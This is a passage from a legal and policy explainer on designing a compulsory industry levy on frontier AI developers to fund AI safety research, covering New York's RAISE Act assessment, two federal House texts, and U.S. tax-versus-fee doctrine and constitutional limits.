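# How to design an industry levy for AI safety research that survives courts and budgets

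## What an earmarked research levy is, and what AI developers are asked to pay now

An earmarked industry levy is a compulsory charge on one industry, and the earmark is the legal rule that reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose. "Levy" here covers any compulsory charge on an industry, whether the statute calls it a tax, fee, assessment or contribution. Cattle producers, telephone companies and electricity utilities in the United States have all paid such levies, for purposes ranging from advertising beef to connecting schools to the internet.

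The levy would be paid by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. It would fund AI safety research, which means work on how to test such models for dangerous abilities and how to keep them under human control. The usual argument for a levy is that developers create the risk being studied, and that research that may take ten years needs steadier funding than a budget legislators reopen every year. The usual objection is that an industry that pays for research will want a say in it, and that legislators will want to spend a full fund on something else.

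### Seven parts and one dollar

A levy has seven parts. The payer is the firm that owes the money. The base is what the levy measures, such as revenue, computing power, or head of cattle, and the rate is the amount owed per unit of the base. A collector takes the payment, a fund holds it, and a spender decides what to buy with it. The purpose is what the law lets the spender use the money for. Statutes often leave out one of these parts, and then an agency or a court has to supply it.

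The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow fees on "large frontier developers". It defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could charge the fees to recover the Center's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend it without further approval from Congress.

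The dollar can be spent on any of 27 listed duties. One is research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which might include a study of how easily outsiders can strip the safeguards from a model. But the dollar could just as well go to another duty, drawing up a list of occupations that deserve priority in job training.

The draft specifies the payer, collector, fund, spender and purpose, but not the base or the rate. The director would have a total to recover but no instruction on how to split it among the companies.

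### Five ways a levy ends

A court can strike down a levy, as the Supreme Court did in 2001 with the assessments that made mushroom growers pay for generic mushroom advertising. A levy can also expire if the legislature gave it a sunset, a date on which the charge or the authority to spend the revenue ends unless renewed. The taxes on oil and chemicals that funded the Superfund cleanup of toxic sites lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress did not reinstate them for about 25 years. The legislature can also repeal a levy, which tends to happen when the payers are few, organised and angry.

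The other ways a levy can fail are harder to notice because payers still get their bills. One is diversion, which means spending earmarked money on a purpose other than the one the levy law names. Several American states have done this with the emergency-call fees on telephone bills. Another is collecting money and never spending it. Customers of nuclear power stations paid into the federal Nuclear Waste Fund for about thirty years to fund a permanent repository, which has not been built.

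A research levy is exposed to all five. The companies that pay it can afford good lawyers, the research it funds is slow to produce results, and few voters would notice if the money were spent on something else.

### The legal ideas behind the drafting choices

A tax raises money for purposes that benefit the public at large, while a fee is tied to a benefit the payer receives or a cost the payer causes. Courts distinguish the two by how the charge works, whatever the statute calls it. The classification affects who may impose the charge, by what majority, and how much an agency may decide for itself. A supervisory assessment, which divides a regulator's costs among the firms it regulates, easily fits the definition of a fee because the need to supervise those firms creates the costs.

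A charge for safety research is harder to justify as a fee. A developer creates part of the need for the research, but a published finding on how to control AI models helps everybody, including companies that never paid. The more widely useful the research is, the more the charge that funds it resembles a tax.

An appropriation is a law that permits the government to spend public money. The Constitution requires one before any money leaves the federal Treasury, so a law that only collects a levy does not permit the government to spend it. Some statutes contain a permanent appropriation, which needs no yearly renewal, and the discussion draft's phrase "without further appropriation" is wording of this type. An authorisation of appropriations is weaker, because it only permits Congress to vote money later, and Congress can vote less than the authorised amount or none.

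A levy must also comply with the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its legislative power to anyone else. Congress may let an agency work out a levy's rate if the statute supplies guidance and limits, which lawyers call an intelligible principle. The Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service, survived a challenge on this ground in 2025. Under a separate rule, private nondelegation, private bodies may advise and assist a government agency but may not govern. This rule matters if a levy's drafter wants a board of scientists or companies to choose the grants.

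Finally, a compelled subsidy is a requirement to pay for private speech with which the payer disagrees. The First Amendment limits such requirements, and research reports are speech. A developer that had to fund an independent institute could object if the institute published a paper with a finding that the developer's models were dangerous. The objection fails if the paper is government speech, meaning that the government sets and controls the message. But many researchers would refuse that control, so a drafter has to trade legal safety against independence.

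### New York's assessment

New York has already made the charge law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it.

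The act charges large frontier developers, which it defines as the federal discussion draft does. A developer qualifies if it has a model above 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, so being based in California does not exempt a developer. Accredited New York colleges doing academic research are exempt.

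Section 1428 contains the charge. Its first subdivision bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and is "paying the required share". The statement consists mostly of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the facts change.

Subdivision 4 sets out the levy itself in one sentence. The department assesses developers "in pro rata shares" to cover its operating expenses for administering the act's obligations, including all direct and indirect costs. Pro rata means in proportion, but the sentence doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Hochul had complained, in the memorandum that DWT quotes, that the original bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity", and the amended text is hardly more specific about money.

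The department's reading of "pro rata" can change a developer's bill by millions of dollars. If supervision cost $10 million a year and only two developers qualified, one with revenue of $60 billion and one with $600 million (the figures are invented), equal shares would be $5 million each. In proportion to revenue, the larger would pay about $9.9 million and the smaller about $99,000. Shares based on training compute, or on revenue from New York customers alone, would produce different amounts. All of these readings are defensible, so a company that dislikes the department's choice has an obvious argument to take to court.

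The act also sets no ceiling on the expenses and no end date for the assessment. The office may adopt further reporting requirements by rule if it finds that they would help safety and transparency, and each new requirement adds to the costs that the developers share. DWT notes that California's similar law gives the responsible agency no comparably broad rulemaking power.

The same power is the natural way to settle the shares. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has worked on other parts of the act, opening a registration portal and issuing guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries large developers must file. News coverage up to November 2026 mentions no proposed rule on the assessment, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the department would publish a proposal through its own channels before the press took an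 interest. A developer drawing up a budget for 2027 should check those channels.

The office may impose $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a company that fails to file a statement or to correct a false one. The penalty for failing to pay is less clear. The office may impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which DWT reads as recovery of the unpaid assessment, so a company that pays late would owe nothing extra. But the subdivision lists this amount among penalties that are added to any other liability, so one could also read it as doubling the bill. The act's large penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not to non-payment.

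The assessment therefore relies on the ban on operating without payment, but the act has no procedure for enforcing that ban against a developer that files its statement and withholds its share. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work even against companies that fail to register, a more obvious violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty subdivision also applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. It defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably overlook the mistake, but rich companies could use it to contest a penalty.

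None of the assessment money is explicitly set aside for research, which the state has arranged separately. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. It is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. The center will also help the supervising office review the companies' safety frameworks. If the office pays for that help, the cost could arguably count among the "direct and indirect costs" of administering the act, and some assessment money would reach researchers indirectly. But that money would pay for reviews of documents, and a research programme funded this way would last only as long as the office kept commissioning work.

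### Fees in two federal texts

Seven weeks after the discussion draft, Obernolte had a second text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that official most of the supervising work. The bill includes a fee in section 4(k)(4), on page 33, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan covers only registration and leaves the fee out.

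| | RAISE Act (New York) | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Frontier developers with over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year | The same, plus licensed verification organisations | Frontier developers with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months |
| Costs to recover | Administering the whole act | All of CAISI's work under three sections | Administering the registration subsection |
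| How payers split the cost | "Pro rata", with no measure | Director decides by rule | No provision |
| Where the money goes | No provision | Separate Treasury account, open to the director without further appropriation | No provision |
| Sanction for non-payment | An amount equal to the assessments owed; ban on operating | None in the fee clause | $10,000 a day; ban on operating |
| End date | None | Three years after enactment | None |

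The fee in the FRONTIER Act covers only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary must charge developers enough to offset the expenses of administering "this subsection", which deals only with taking in disclosure statements and publishing a list of the companies that filed. The fee does not cover reviewing incident reports, which comes under a different subsection, or licensing the outside organisations that check the largest developers, which comes under a different section. It would have covered the whole regime if the clause had said "this Act" instead of "this subsection".

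The clause also doesn't specify where the money goes. Federal law by default requires an agency to deposit its receipts in the general fund of the Treasury, and the agency then needs an appropriation to spend an equal sum. So the fee might offset the government's cost of registration without adding to the Under Secretary's budget.

The bill's enforcement is far stricter than New York's. A company that fails to pay on time owes $10,000 for each day, and either the federal Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in may sue for it. This is a heavy penalty for a fee that may amount to the upkeep of a web page and a few salaries, and the drafter probably had missing or false statements in mind more than late payments.

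The two federal texts define the payer differently, so they cover different companies. For example, a young laboratory might have trained a frontier model, spent $1.5 billion over three years and earned $60 million in that time. It would pay nothing under the Great American AI Act draft or in New York, but it would pay under the FRONTIER Act. Spending is arguably the better test for a levy based on risk, since a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers, though revenue is a better test of ability to pay.

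The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but never lower them, so regulation can only shrink the group of payers. Because the cost to be recovered is fixed, each payer that leaves raises the bill for the rest. The clauses that grant this power also refer to lettered subsections of the definitions section, but the definitions are numbered. This is a trivial error of the kind committees fix, but it is in the rule that determines who owes money.

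The Great American AI Act draft is much the better designed of the two as a funding instrument. The Center's director must set fees by public rulemaking, at levels reasonably calculated to recover the Center's costs and no more. The draft also creates a separate fund, whose money does not expire at the end of a fiscal year. Still, three features would worry a lawyer or a budget officer.

One is the breadth of the costs. Developers and verification organisations would together pay for everything the Center does under the section that creates it, including evaluating foreign AI systems and helping federal agencies use AI against fraud. It is hard to argue that an American developer causes the cost of studying its Chinese rivals, so a charge that pays for such work starts to look more like a tax than a fee.

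The fees could replace ordinary funding or duplicate it. The draft authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft describes the fee authority as additional, but the draft does little to keep it that way. If appropriators saw $60 million in fees coming in, they could vote $40 million and call the Center fully funded. This is substitution, a cut in general funding for a purpose because a levy now pays for it. The draft also lets the fees recover costs "incurred by the Center", with no deduction for costs that Congress has already covered, so on a literal reading developers could pay for work that taxpayers had already funded.

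The third is the sunset, which ends the whole section, including the fund and the fee authority, three years after enactment. The section has no provision for money left in the account, and the director would have no authority to spend it after the sunset, even though it was free of fiscal-year limits. This is especially a problem for research, because researchers with a grant made in the third year would still have bills to pay in the fifth.

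None of the three charges reserves money for safety research. The Great American AI Act draft allows spending on it, but as one of 27 duties, and a director under pressure to license verification organisations on time would have good reason to put licensing first.

Levies are only part of what supervision would cost the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. These payments go from one private firm to another, so they are not levies, but they would probably be many times larger than the registration fee, and a developer facing a new research levy would cite them. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties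 of this kind on developers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan names New York's act among the targets. If those duties were preempted, the assessment would have few costs left to cover.

### Taxes on tokens, stock and revenue

Several politicians and AI companies have proposed much larger charges, mostly to help workers and the public finances. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" to the news site Axios, named after the small units of text that language models read and write. Despite its name, the tax would be charged on revenue. The government would take about 3% of what a company earns each time someone uses its model and redistribute the money. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion would pay $1.8 billion a year, eighteen times the yearly sum that the discussion draft authorises for CAISI.

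Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would spend contributions from the leading AI companies on infrastructure and retraining workers. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% tax paid in stock. In September 2026, the press reported a House bill to tax tokens.

A research levy could use one of these bases for its own purpose, but some are more suitable than others. Tokens are easy to count when a company runs the model on its own servers, but nearly impossible to count when it publishes the model's weights and other people run it on theirs. A true token tax would therefore favour developers that release their models openly. A flat charge per token would also be the same for a cheap small model as for the most capable one, although the most capable models need most of the safety research. A levy on revenue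 avoids both problems, but collects nothing from a laboratory that trains for years before it sells anything.

Stock is the hardest form of payment to use. It would be worth an enormous sum on paper, but its value would depend on the same boom the research is meant to scrutinise. A research programme has to pay salaries every month, and it can't use shares in a private company to pay them until the shares are sold. While it held the shares, the fund would also have a financial interest in the companies whose products its researchers were testing.

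## Deciding whether the charge is a tax or a fee in federal law

After choosing who pays and on what base, a drafter still has to decide whether to write the levy as a tax or a fee. Federal law has no single definition of either word. Courts use different tests for different questions, so the same charge can be a tax in one lawsuit and a fee in another. The parties also argue for whichever label suits them. Cable companies escaped a charge in 1974 because it went beyond a fee. In 1992 a telephone company needed the charge imposed on it to be a fee, and the regulator, which had named it a "periodic fee", argued that it was a tax.

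### Three tests and the charges behind them

The narrowest idea of a fee comes from the Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). A 1952 statute lets federal agencies charge for their services by regulation, taking into account the cost to the government, the "value to the recipient" and other factors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on this statute to charge cable television systems 30 cents a year per subscriber. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the FCC set this rate by dividing the total direct and indirect cost of regulating cable by the number of cable subscribers in the country.

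The Court rejected this method. It reasoned that a fee pays for something an applicant asks for, such as a licence to practise medicine or run a broadcasting station, and that the applicant gets a benefit other people don't share. Cable regulation was also meant to protect the public, so the agency could not charge the companies the entire cost as a fee. The justices read the 1952 statute as permitting only fees, because letting agencies set taxes would have raised a constitutional problem.

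On the same day, the Supreme Court applied this reading to the Federal Power Commission, which had spread its costs across the utilities and gas companies it regulated. The statute allowed a charge only to "each identifiable recipient for a measurable unit or amount of Government service" that gave the recipient a special benefit. Congress later got around this limit with a law requiring the Commission's successor to recover all its costs from the industry.

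The federal appeals court in Boston took a broader view of fees in *San Juan Cellular Telephone Company v. Public Service Commission of Puerto Rico*, in an opinion by its chief judge, Stephen Breyer (1992). The regulator had required a private mobile telephone company to pay 3% of its gross revenue as a condition of its permit, while a government-owned competitor paid nothing. Federal courts may not stop the collection of Puerto Rico's taxes, so the regulator argued that the charge was a tax and that the company had sued in the wrong court.

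Breyer described a spectrum from the classic tax to the classic regulatory fee. A legislature imposes the classic tax on many or all citizens to raise money for the whole community. An agency imposes the classic fee on the firms it regulates, to discourage some conduct or to cover the costs of regulation. For charges in the middle, courts look mainly at how the government spends the money. Courts treated one state charge on trucks as a tax because the money helped to build highways, but treated another in the same state as a fee because it paid for identifying authorised vehicles.

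The Puerto Rico charge was a fee. An agency imposed it, and the money went into a special fund that paid for "specialized investigations and studies", expert services and equipment. This gives some support to funding research with a fee, although the regulator needed these studies for its own work.

Money left unspent after five years went to Puerto Rico's general fund, which Breyer accepted because nothing suggested that the sums would be large. He contrasted this with a Connecticut truck registration fee that a court had called a tax. That fee raised $10 million to cover regulatory costs of $90,000. A research levy whose fund grows much faster than researchers can spend it would have the same weakness.

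The third case is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans have health insurance or make a payment. The Anti-Injunction Act forbids lawsuits that would stop the government from collecting a tax. Congress had written both statutes and had called the payment a "penalty" rather than a tax, and the justices followed that label in deciding whether the Anti-Injunction Act applied. They decided it did not, so the challengers could sue before anyone had paid.

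On the constitutional question, a majority of the justices disregarded the label. People would pay the charge to the Internal Revenue Service with their tax returns. The amount would depend partly on income and usually be far below the price of insurance, and the charge would raise billions of dollars a year. Because it worked like a tax, Congress could impose it under its taxing power. A drafter's choice of label can therefore control some of the consequences of a charge without freeing it from constitutional limits.

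### Clear words from Congress

Whether a charge is a tax or a fee makes no difference to the nondelegation doctrine, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But before asking whether Congress may let an agency set a charge, a court asks whether Congress has done so. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a case about charges on pipeline companies for a safety programme, the Supreme Court said that Congress must clearly indicate its intention to let an agency recover costs that don't directly benefit the payers, whether through a fee or a tax.

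Two disputes over President Trump's charges have made the rule more important. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices struck down tariffs he had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 statute lets a president respond to foreign threats in several ways, one of which is to "regulate" importation. Trump had used it to put a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

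Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that tariffs are taxes and that the power to regulate something does not ordinarily include the power to tax it. Many statutes let the executive regulate, but the government could not identify one in which that power included taxation. When Congress has delegated its tariff powers, it has done so explicitly and with strict limits. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough without that doctrine.

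The disagreement matters little for an AI levy, because all six agreed that this power to regulate did not include a power to tax. A law that lets the Commerce Department regulate frontier models, or set conditions for releasing them, would be a poor basis for a research levy, and an executive order without a statute behind it would be worse.

The second dispute is over a $100,000 payment that Trump introduced by proclamation in September 2025 for new H-1B visas, which let employers bring in skilled foreign workers. Ordinary fees for the visa total between $2,000 and $5,000. Business groups challenged the payment in Washington, D.C., in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. Judge Beryl Howell decided the case in December 2025, two months before the tariff ruling. She rejected the argument that the president lacked the power to impose the charge, Mekelburg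 (2025) reported in *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*.

Four days after that ruling, a lawyer for the Chamber of Commerce argued in a letter to the appeals court that the same logic applied to the visa payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026).

Twenty states won the argument in Massachusetts on 8 June, when Judge Leo Sorokin (2026) ruled in *State of California et al. v. Markwayne Mullin et al* that the payment was a tax "regardless of what the payment is called" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). He cited the 2012 health insurance decision. The immigration statute lets the president impose "restrictions", "rules" and "limitations" on entry, but Sorokin held that none of these words ordinarily includes a power to tax (passage reproduced on TaxProf Blog).

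According to Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?*, Sorokin accepted that the immigration service may charge for the cost of processing applications, but not that it may use those charges to raise large amounts of revenue. Only about 85 employers had paid the $100,000 H-1B charge by February 2026, which comes to roughly $8.5 million. A charge can evidently count as a tax even when its main effect is to deter people.

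In July the appeals court in Boston refused to suspend Sorokin's decision while the government appealed. Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026) reported that the judges cited the 1989 standard and noted that the government had not explained why it shouldn't apply. So the administration might have lost this round even if it had persuaded the judges that the payment was a fee.

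A California judge blocked the $100,000 H-1B payment on 30 September for a different reason. The agencies had skipped the rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and takes comments, so the judge did not need to decide whether the payment was a tax or a fee. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 through that procedure. Using the procedure would fix the procedural fault, but a fee of that size would still need a statute that permits it.

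None of these rulings is final. The government has appealed both of its defeats, and the Chamber's appeal was still before the D.C. Circuit in late September (Eakin, 2026, *Chamber Says H-1B Fee Renewal Requires Court Relief*). The immigration service has begun to approve some petitions without the payment, according to an immigration law firm cited in *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Sorokin's reasoning is probably the better guide for a drafter because it follows closely from the tariff ruling, which Howell did not have. But an appeals court could still decide that control over who enters the country is a special case.

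### Where the bill must start

The Constitution requires "bills for raising revenue" to originate in the House of Representatives, although the Senate may amend them. A payer can challenge a levy on this ground years after it becomes law. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), a man convicted of two misdemeanours challenged the $25 special assessment imposed for each, arguing that the provision had originated in the Senate. The money went mainly to a fund for crime victims.

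The Supreme Court agreed to decide the question but rejected his claim. A bill that creates a particular government programme and raises money to support it is not a bill for raising revenue, even if some of the money ends up in the general Treasury. A levy reserved for safety research fits this description well. The argument would be much weaker if half the proceeds went to the general fund.

The justices left open whether the answer would change if the payers had no connection with the programme, though they suggested in a footnote that it might. They noted that one can fairly attribute some of the cost of helping victims to people who commit crimes. Frontier developers have an obvious connection with research on the safety of frontier models, but a weaker one with, for example, retraining office workers whose employers bought software from somebody else.

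Starting the bill in the House takes little effort and removes the Origination Clause issue. The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act are both House texts. Senators who want to write the levy themselves can put it into a revenue bill that the House has already passed, as the Senate did with the Affordable Care Act. The House also enforces the clause itself by returning Senate bills that it thinks raise revenue, and it may object to a charge that a court would have allowed.

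### Who holds the money during a lawsuit

The Anti-Injunction Act gives a federal tax a large practical advantage. A company that thinks it doesn't owe the tax must generally pay it, ask for a refund and then sue, so the government keeps receiving the money during a dispute that may take years. Without this protection, a payer can sue at once and ask a judge to stop collection, which could leave a research programme unable to fund its second year's grants.

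The H-1B payment had no such protection, and a single trial judge stopped it nationwide. The tariffs lasted longer because the lower courts that ruled against them suspended their own decisions, so the government kept collecting until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A levy's drafter can't count on a judge to suspend a ruling. Continued collection also increases the refunds the government owes if it loses, so a pay-first rule helps a sound levy much more than a doubtful one.

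Because the label matters under the Anti-Injunction Act, a drafter can give the levy the Act's protection by having the statute treat it as a tax. Congress did this with the charge on health insurers and self-insured employer plans that funds the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which pays for studies comparing medical treatments. The statute calls the charge a "fee", but the charge is in the Internal Revenue Code, and a clause treats it as a tax for the purposes of the Code's procedural rules, which include the Anti-Injunction Act.

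State charges come under a different statute, the Tax Injunction Act, which keeps challenges to state taxes out of the federal trial courts if the state's own courts offer an adequate remedy. Breyer, writing about the Puerto Rican version, explained that such laws are meant to stop taxpayers from disrupting a government's budget and making it bear the risk that they become insolvent before they pay. The risk of insolvency is real with AI laboratories, some of which spend much more than they earn.

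Federal law decides what counts as a tax under the Tax Injunction Act, whatever the state's own definition. Under Breyer's approach, New York's assessment looks like a fee because it covers the cost of supervising the companies that pay it, although this is less clear because the money doesn't go into a special fund. Still, a developer could probably sue in federal court to stop the assessment before paying anything.

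### Exports, past conduct and ownership

The Constitution also restricts what a levy may be based on. The Export Clause forbids Congress to tax "articles exported from any state". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied it to a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo, which paid for maintaining harbours. The government defended the charge as a fee for using the harbours. The justices unanimously held that it was a tax and that exporters did not owe it, because the value of a ship's cargo is a poor measure of how much the ship uses a harbour. A ship needs no more dredging when its cargo is more valuable.

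It is uncertain whether the clause covers foreign sales of AI services. Suppose a developer owes a 0.1% levy on revenue of $60 billion, a third of it from customers abroad (these figures are invented). If the clause applied, the developer could withhold $20 million of its $60 million bill.

The Export Clause protects "articles", which most naturally means goods, and when a customer in Paris sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia, only text leaves the country. A developer could respond that the Supreme Court has also used the clause to strike down taxes on services, including insurance for exported cargo. But those services helped to ship physical goods, so the rulings don't help the developer very much. A company that sends a copy of its model to a foreign buyer is closer to an exporter of goods and would have a better claim. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause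 covers either situation.

A drafter can avoid the problem by leaving out sales to foreign customers, but this shrinks the base and gives companies a reason to book sales abroad. The levy could instead be based on computing power used for training or on research and development spending. Net income would also be a safer base than gross revenue, because the Court held in 1918 that a general income tax may include profits from exporting.

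In August 2025 the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the federal government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Chips are plainly "articles" under the Constitution's ban on export taxes, and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications, so the arrangement looked vulnerable to legal challenge. But Nvidia and AMD, which had the best standing to sue, wanted the licences.

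In December Trump announced a 25% share for a more powerful Nvidia chip. The following month the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which could apply to chips passing through on their way to China. The tariff has firmer statutory support because it was imposed under a trade statute that expressly mentions duties. The earlier bargain is a bad model for a research levy, because a company that pays for a favour has no reason to keep paying once it no longer needs the favour.

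Courts may also reject a charge because it is retroactive. *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) concerned a 1992 law that required companies to pay for the health care of retired coal miners. Eastern had transferred its coal business to a subsidiary in 1965 and later sold the subsidiary, but the law made Eastern responsible for more than 1,000 retirees, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five justices held that the law was unconstitutional as applied to Eastern. Four of them called it a taking of property without compensation, and Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on due process.

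That split makes the case hard to apply, but its facts show the risk of billing developers for models they trained years ago. A company that trained one large model in 2023 and then left the field would resemble Eastern. Basing this year's levy on last year's revenue is much safer, as long as the payer is still developing frontier models. Courts also tolerate taxes that are retroactive for a short period. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a change in tax law that applied to transactions from a little over a year before.

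A levy on stock might have to be apportioned. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population, and a tax on owning property is generally direct. If the levy were apportioned, Californians would owe about 12% of the total, matching their share of the country's population, even though most of the leading laboratories are in California. A state with no AI companies would still owe its share.

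Supporters of Senator Sanders's 50% tax could answer that it is a tax on doing business and uses stock only to measure the amount. The title of Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* points towards this defence by describing a tax on "activity". Courts have accepted a similar argument for a tax on doing business as a corporation, but that tax took a small percentage of income. A research levy need not depend on whether the argument would also cover a tax of half of a company's shares.

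### Classifying three AI charges

If a developer submits a model and the government spends $2 million on staff and computing to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, a $2 million charge is a fee under any of the tests. The recipient is identifiable, the service is measurable, and the developer gets a report that it may need before release. The public benefits too, but that needn't make the charge a tax. One of the decisions that Breyer cited let the nuclear regulator charge for environmental reviews and hearings that were part of licensing. If the government charged $10 million and spent the extra $8 million on general research, that $8 million would look like a tax.

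A supervisory assessment is harder to classify. The FCC's cable charge was one, and it failed because the 1952 statute allowed only fees in the narrow sense. If Congress had clearly told the FCC to recover the full cost of regulating cable, the benefit to the public would not have mattered. A supervisory assessment is close to the fee end of Breyer's spectrum, unless much of the agency's work has little to do with the payers.

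A levy for public safety research has features of both a tax and a fee. Only a few companies pay it, and the money goes into a special fund, as with a regulatory fee. But published research helps others as much as the payers, so the levy is not a fee in the 1974 sense. On Breyer's spectrum, it resembles the truck charge that built highways useful to truckers and everyone else.

Courts have called some industry programmes fees, including a levy on milk sales that partly funded price support for milk. A developer's opponents could cite these cases, but the milk payments went back to the dairy industry. Safety research could be closer to that case if it mainly solved problems that stopped developers from selling their models. But a drafter who designed the programme this way to win the argument that the levy is a fee would give up much of the reason for having it.

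The classification has different consequences for each charge:

| | Evaluation of the payer's model | Supervisory assessment | Public safety research levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority needed | The 1952 statute may suffice | A clear statute | A clear statute |
| Must the bill start in the House? | No | Probably not | Probably not, if the money stays in the research fund |
| Can a payer sue before paying? | Yes | Yes, unless the statute treats the charge as a tax | No, if the statute treats the levy as a tax |
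| Export Clause risk | Low, if the charge matches the work | Higher if shares follow revenue | Depends on whether the base includes exports |

The research levy is safest as an express tax that Congress itself imposes on the business of developing frontier models. If Congress instead writes a fee and a court decides it is a tax, the levy may lack the clear authority it needs, and payers can stop collection while they contest it. If a court thinks an express tax works more like a fee, little harm follows, because the statute already provides the authority and the procedure.

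Writing the levy as a tax subjects it to the limits on export taxes and direct taxes. But a court would probably apply those limits even if the levy were written as a fee, since the harbour charge was supposed to be a fee and still failed. So the drafter has to choose a suitable base either way.

The disadvantages of a tax are mainly political. It has to go through the tax-writing committees, whose members may know little about AI and want the revenue for other purposes. Some legislators have also promised never to vote for a tax. Congress could soften these disadvantages by following the example of the medical research charge, which it called a "fee" but gave the procedural protection of a tax.

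Drafters should also keep the research levy separate from charges for evaluation and supervision. The Great American AI Act draft would recover the cost of all three through one set of fees, so a successful challenge to the research portion could hold up money for routine testing. Separate charges, and a clause preserving the rest of the act if a court strikes one down, would let developers challenge the research levy without interrupting the evaluations they need to release their models.

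## Passing the levy in a state

Whether the levy is a tax or a fee can also affect how many votes it needs in a state legislature. California is the most important example, because most of the leading AI laboratories are based there. A state tax in California needs two thirds of all members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, while a charge that is not a tax needs only a majority, or 41 and 21.

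### California before and after 2010

The two-thirds rule dates from Proposition 13, a 1978 ballot initiative best known for limiting property taxes. The initiative didn't define "tax", so the courts had to. The leading case began with a 1991 act that charged companies whose products had left lead in the environment. The money paid to test children for lead poisoning and provide follow-up care. The state health department based each company's charge on its responsibility for the contamination or its market share, and a company that could show it had not contributed owed nothing.

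The legislature had passed the act by a simple majority. Sinclair Paint paid $97,825.26 for 1991 and sued for a refund, arguing that the charge was a tax. The company had received nothing in return, and the act required only that it pay. Two lower courts agreed with Sinclair, but Justice Chin wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1997) that the charge was a regulatory fee.

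He reasoned that a state may make a business pay to reduce the harm its products cause, and that this counts as regulation even if the business gets no benefit. A large charge also discourages the sale of dangerous products and encourages companies to develop safer ones. It made no difference that the state collected the money after the damage was done.

Chin required that the fees not exceed the reasonable cost of the programme or pay for unrelated purposes. The payer's products must have a causal link to the harm, and each payer's share must bear a reasonable relationship to the burden that payer created. Sinclair could still go back to trial and try to prove that its fee failed one of these tests.

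Shell later sought a refund of what it had paid in 2002, because paint, rather than petrol, causes most childhood lead poisoning, but it lost. Courthouse News reported that the courts measured responsibility by lead contamination in the environment rather than by the number of poisoned children. The legislature therefore had some freedom to choose how to measure harm.

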